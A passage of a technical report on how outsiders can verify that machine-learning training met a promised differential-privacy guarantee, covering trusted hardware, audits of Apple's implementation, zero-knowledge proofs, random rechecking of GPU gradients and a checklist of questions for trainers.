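Suppose the hospitals don't trust the cloud company but do trust the chipmakers and the physical security of the data center. Each can tokenize its notes on its own machines, release its data key to a confidential virtual machine only after attestation, and train there with a GPU in confidential mode. Eichner and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, though only as a future application: pooling the encrypted data in TEEs and training there. The hospitals would then see no averages from individual rounds, and one program would add the noise once. The hospitals' adapter fits on a single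 GPU, so confidential mode should add only a small delay to each step. But the hospitals' rules forbid pooling notes, so they would need their regulator to confirm that encrypted pooling is allowed. A provider that attacks its own servers' memory bus could still defeat these protections.

The hardest case is when the hospitals trust neither the cloud company nor the chipmakers' protections. MPC and HE require neither kind of trust, but they are too slow for this job, since one pass over 1,000 long notes would take days even with much smaller models. The practical answer is for each hospital to buy a GPU, train on its own premises, and then combine the adapters as in the first case. Each hospital's own administrators would then run the machine instead of a cloud operator. A hospital that can't do this would have to shrink the task, for example by training only a final classification layer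 under HE, as HETAL does.

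## Checking that the promised protection was applied

If each hospital adds its own noise, the other two have to trust that it did. Nobody can tell by looking at a finished adapter how much noise went into it, and leaving the noise out makes the adapter better. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.4% of images correctly without DP-SGD, 72.2% when trained using DP-SGD with an ε of 8, and 53.5% with an ε of 2. A company that had promised an ε of 2 could gain 39 percentage points of accuracy by skipping the noise.

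A trainer could also clip less, reuse old noise, use larger batches than it declared, or apply DP in only some steps. Honest mistakes can also weaken the protection. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* audited 12 open-source DP libraries, including Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, and found 13 privacy violations.

### Apple's differential privacy system

Apple has said since 2016 that differential privacy protects the usage data it collects from its devices, which add noise before uploading. The example involves data collection rather than model training, but it shows how outsiders can check a company's claim and what they may find.

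Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's computers. They found that it allowed a privacy loss (ε) of 16 per day, a figure Apple had not explained. That value lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of nearly nine million. They also noted that Apple could raise the limit without anyone knowing. Apple disputed many of the findings and stressed that users choose whether to share data, according to Unwanted Witness' *How One of Apple's Key Privacy Safeguards Falls Short*.

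Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, ran the noise-adding code from two newer versions of macOS and tested whether its output matched the advertised guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited violated differential privacy, and these five handled 87% of the data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in Sequoia. Every mechanism that used floating-point noise failed because of known rounding flaws. Some configurations used secure aggregation with the device's own noise switched off, so anyone with access to the logs could read the unaggregated records.

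Both studies were possible because Apple's code runs on computers that researchers can buy. When a company trains a model on its own servers, outsiders cannot examine the code in this way, so the company has to supply evidence that it applied the protection.

### Three kinds of evidence

Besides audits and attestation, a trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a statement such as "I clipped every gradient" is true, without revealing anything else.

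| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The run leaks at least a certain amount | Whether it leaks more | Up to millions of training runs for the tightest results |
| Attestation | A particular program ran on genuine hardware | Bugs in the program, stolen signing keys | Training steps 11 to 24% longer on B200 GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The trainer carried out the agreed steps | Whether the steps and the data were the right ones | About 100 hours for one small image model |

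An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so it can disprove a trainer's claim but not confirm it. As Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confidential-DPproof*, tighter audits need access to intermediate models and some of the data, which the trainer may have good reason to keep secret.

Querying the finished model is not enough to confirm a privacy guarantee. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every private training algorithm has a non-private counterpart whose models look the same to an auditor who queries them without a secret key, but reveal the training data to someone who has the key.

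Attestation is more informative when the whole run fits inside protected hardware, because a regulator can then read the program and check that it adds the noise. It is weaker when a company certifies training on its own server, because the company has the physical access and control of the operating system that the published attacks needed to forge attestations.

### Proving the steps without showing the data

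*Confidential-DPproof* is a protocol between a trainer and an auditor. It works as follows:

1. The trainer announces the ε and δ it intends to achieve. The two parties agree on the training program, including the batch size, clipping limit, noise level and number of steps.
2. The trainer commits to its data. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the auditor can't read the contents and the trainer can't change them later.
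3. The two parties create a random seed together. The trainer commits to a random string such as 1011, and the auditor replies with its own, such as 0110. The seed has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1101.
4. The trainer uses the seed to choose the batches and draw the noise. It then proves that it ran every step of the agreed program on the committed data.

Without the third step, a dishonest trainer could try many seeds and keep one that gives unusually small noise. The trainer has to fix its string before it sees the auditor's. The auditor never sees the trainer's string, so it can't regenerate the noise and subtract it.

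With this protocol, Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 91% accuracy with a certified ε of 0.55 in about 100 hours. That accuracy is far higher than private training from scratch usually reaches, probably because they trained a small model on features learned from public images.

The proof covers only what the two parties agreed to prove. The program in *Confidential-DPproof* shuffles the examples, but the privacy accounting assumes random sampling, so the true ε could be higher than the certified one. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the correctness of the accounting as out of scope.

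*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the trainer also chooses the data. For example, a hospital could enter every patient's notes ten times. The proof would still be valid, but the ε for each patient could be ten times as high. One suggested remedy is to have independent, trusted parties supply the data and to prove that each record carries the signature of a single individual.

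### The cost of proofs

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves that ordinary training, without clipping or noise, was done correctly. After each step, Kaizen produces a proof that also covers all the earlier steps, so the trainer ends up with a single 1.36 MB proof however long the run was. Checking it takes about a tenth of a second.

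Producing the proofs is much slower. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported 22 minutes per step for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later reported about 15 minutes in *zkLLMPoT*. The private CIFAR-10 runs by Ge and colleagues lasted 5,000 steps. Proving that many steps at 15 minutes each would take 52 days, and proving the actual runs would take far longer because they used batches of 2,048 images.

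Ge and colleagues put the slowdown from proof-based methods at more than 1,000 times for models with 10 million parameters. Faster proofs are possible for ordinary training. *zkDL* (2023) needs less than a second per step for a network of that size, but it doesn't cover clipping and noise, so it doesn't show how long a proof of private training would take.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove how the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use these proofs to test a secret model for memorization, because an unusually low error on a text suggests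 that the text was in the training data. The trainer can't swap in a safer model for the test, but the result is still an audit and can't establish an ε.

### Rechecking a random tenth of the work

Ge and colleagues use attestation on servers whose main processor has a TEE but whose GPUs don't. The TEE rechecks a random part of the gradients the GPU sends, because otherwise the trainer could cheat.

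The TEE holds the official copy of the model, the optimizer's running averages and the random seeds. The GPU holds the training data and a working copy of the model. Each step goes like this:

1. The TEE tells the GPU which examples are in the batch. The GPU computes and clips each example's gradient, averages them and sends the result.
2. The TEE rejects the average if it is longer than the clipping limit, which an honest average can't be.
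3. With a probability of 10%, the TEE decides to recompute the average from the same batch. It makes this choice only after the GPU has sent its answer.
4. The TEE releases the seed for that step's noise, and both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model.

The order prevents the GPU from adjusting its gradient to cancel the noise. The TEE runs its checks while training continues and signs a certificate only after every check has passed.

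If the TEE checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of M forged steps is

1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.1, the TEE catches a single forged step 10% of the time, at least one of ten forged steps 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty 99.5% of the time.

The table shows the time for one pass over the data for four of the language tasks, including the best and worst results. Ge and colleagues estimated the training times inside the TEE from a few steps.

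| Model and task | Private training on the GPU | With 10% of steps checked | Entirely inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 302 seconds | 315 seconds (4.4% longer) | 2,549 seconds (8.4 times) |
| GPT-2 Small, text from structured facts (WebNLG) | 109 seconds | 115 seconds (5.6% longer) | 1,001 seconds (9.2 times) |
| RoBERTa-large, matching questions (QQP) | 1,724 seconds | 1,911 seconds (10.8% longer) | 15,590 seconds (9.0 times) |
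| RoBERTa-base, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 632 seconds | 726 seconds (14.9% longer) | 5,023 seconds (8.0 times) |

Checking was harder for the CIFAR-10 image model because each check took about 20 times as much computation. With 2% of steps checked, training took 13% longer, but by the formula above, fifty forged steps would escape detection 36% of the time. Checking 5% of steps reduces this to 8% but makes training 31% longer.

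### The rounding allowance

Even when a GPU does the computation correctly, its result won't match the TEE's exactly, because the two add numbers in different orders and round at different points. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

The TEE therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest GPU can introduce errors within that allowance at every step. For the RoBERTa models, the TEE accepts differences of up to about 0.012 times the clipping limit. Over the longest run, which has 15,330 steps, errors of that size could add up to about 180 times the clipping limit, even if the TEE checked every step.

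Ge and colleagues limit this by having the TEE add up the differences it finds when it checks steps, and stop the run if the total gets too large. Even without cheating, some differences are unusually large, typically when an example's gradient is very close to the clipping limit. For those, the TEE recomputes the step with more digits, and it limits how many times this can happen.

With these limits, a RoBERTa run with hidden pushes totaling more than 5.5 times the clipping limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. For GPT-2, the total is 9.5 times the limit. In the experiments, a push of one clipping limit helped a cheater about as much as one fully forged step, so a patient cheater could gain the equivalent of nine or ten forged steps on GPT-2 with little risk. If ten of forty forged steps escaped detection in this way, the chance of catching the cheater would fall from 98.5% to 95.8%.

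These settings are valid only for a particular combination of GPU and TEE software. A new type of GPU needs a new calibration.

### Why the threshold is fifty steps

The design isn't meant to catch a trainer who forges fewer than fifty steps. Ge and colleagues chose this threshold by testing how much a cheater could gain. In their tests, the cheater secretly trains a second model without noise and submits gradients that steer the official model toward it, at the steps where this helps most. They tried three variants, which aimed at different checkpoints of the secret model.

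With an ε of 2, fifty forged steps gained less than one point on every task except one, where they gained 2.3 points. On two of the datasets, membership inference worked no better against the models with forged steps than against honestly trained ones. But cheating can gain much more under other conditions. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, 120 forged steps raised accuracy from 72.2% to 85.4%.

The threshold therefore rests on the attacks they tested, all of which were meant to make the model more accurate. A trainer who wanted to leak a particular record could do far more damage. Suppose the forged gradient points one way if a patient's note is in the data and the opposite way if it isn't. The TEE still adds noise, but only enough to hide one note's share of the batch. In the WebNLG runs, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.68 times the clipping limit, while a forged batch of 32 could push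 the sum by 32 times the limit in either direction. One such step could reveal whether the note is in the data to someone who sees the checkpoints, and the TEE would detect the forgery only one time in ten.

Ge and colleagues include a worst-case theorem for this. If the trainer forges M of T steps on a dataset of N examples, the effective ε is approximately

ε′ ≈ ε · √(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1))

WebNLG has 18,025 examples and 5,630 steps, so fifty forged steps would multiply ε by about 3,400. The paper describes this factor as reaching "hundreds in practical settings", but the formula gives thousands or more for every language task the paper lists.

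They answer that such an attack wouldn't improve the model, so a company that cares about accuracy has no reason to try it. That is plausible, especially since the company already has the data and could leak it more easily in other ways. But on this argument, the certificate is only evidence that cheating wouldn't have improved accuracy, and it doesn't prove that training met the declared ε.

### Who the certificate protects

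The design certifies differential privacy but does not hide the data from the GPU's owner. The GPU stores the whole dataset in readable form, can identify the examples in each batch, and receives the noise seed after every step. Anyone who keeps those seeds can regenerate the noise that the guarantee depends on. The certificate is therefore useful to people who receive the model, provided the trainer keeps the data and seeds secret.

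This certificate suits a hospital that owns its GPUs and wants to convince a regulator or its patients that its adapter is private. If the hospital rented the GPUs, the cloud company could read every note, even with a valid certificate.

### What to ask a trainer to document

NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. To help organizations judge such promises, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025; SP 800-226). The guidelines arrange the factors behind a guarantee in a pyramid and list common pitfalls, called privacy hazards. The pyramid includes the privacy parameters and the unit of privacy, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*.

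The checklist below starts with these factors and adds questions raised by the failures in published systems:

- What are ε and δ for the whole run, and how does the trainer define adjacent datasets? If the same people's data is used again, how much does ε grow? Apple's limit of 16 applied to a single day.
- What is the unit of privacy: a note, a patient or a hospital? How many records can one person contribute, and who checked for duplicates?
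- Who does the guarantee cover? It may hold for someone who has every checkpoint, or only for someone who has the final model. Who could have seen the noise, the seeds or the batches?
- Did the program form its batches in the way that the privacy accounting assumes?
- What else did the trainer derive from the data? *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) warns that applying DP-SGD alone is sometimes not enough for a rigorous guarantee, and names tokenizers as one reason. For example, a tokenizer built from clinical notes could have a patient's surname in its vocabulary.
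- Which library drew the noise, in which version, and how does it avoid the rounding flaws that affected Apple's system?
- How accurate is the model for small groups? NIST's presentation of the 2023 draft warned that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. For the hospitals, this means testing the adapter on rare diagnoses.
- How does the trainer protect the original data? The same presentation warned that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server.
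- What evidence is there that the run followed this description? The trainer should supply the attestation, proof or audit itself, along with the program it refers to and a list of what it doesn't cover.
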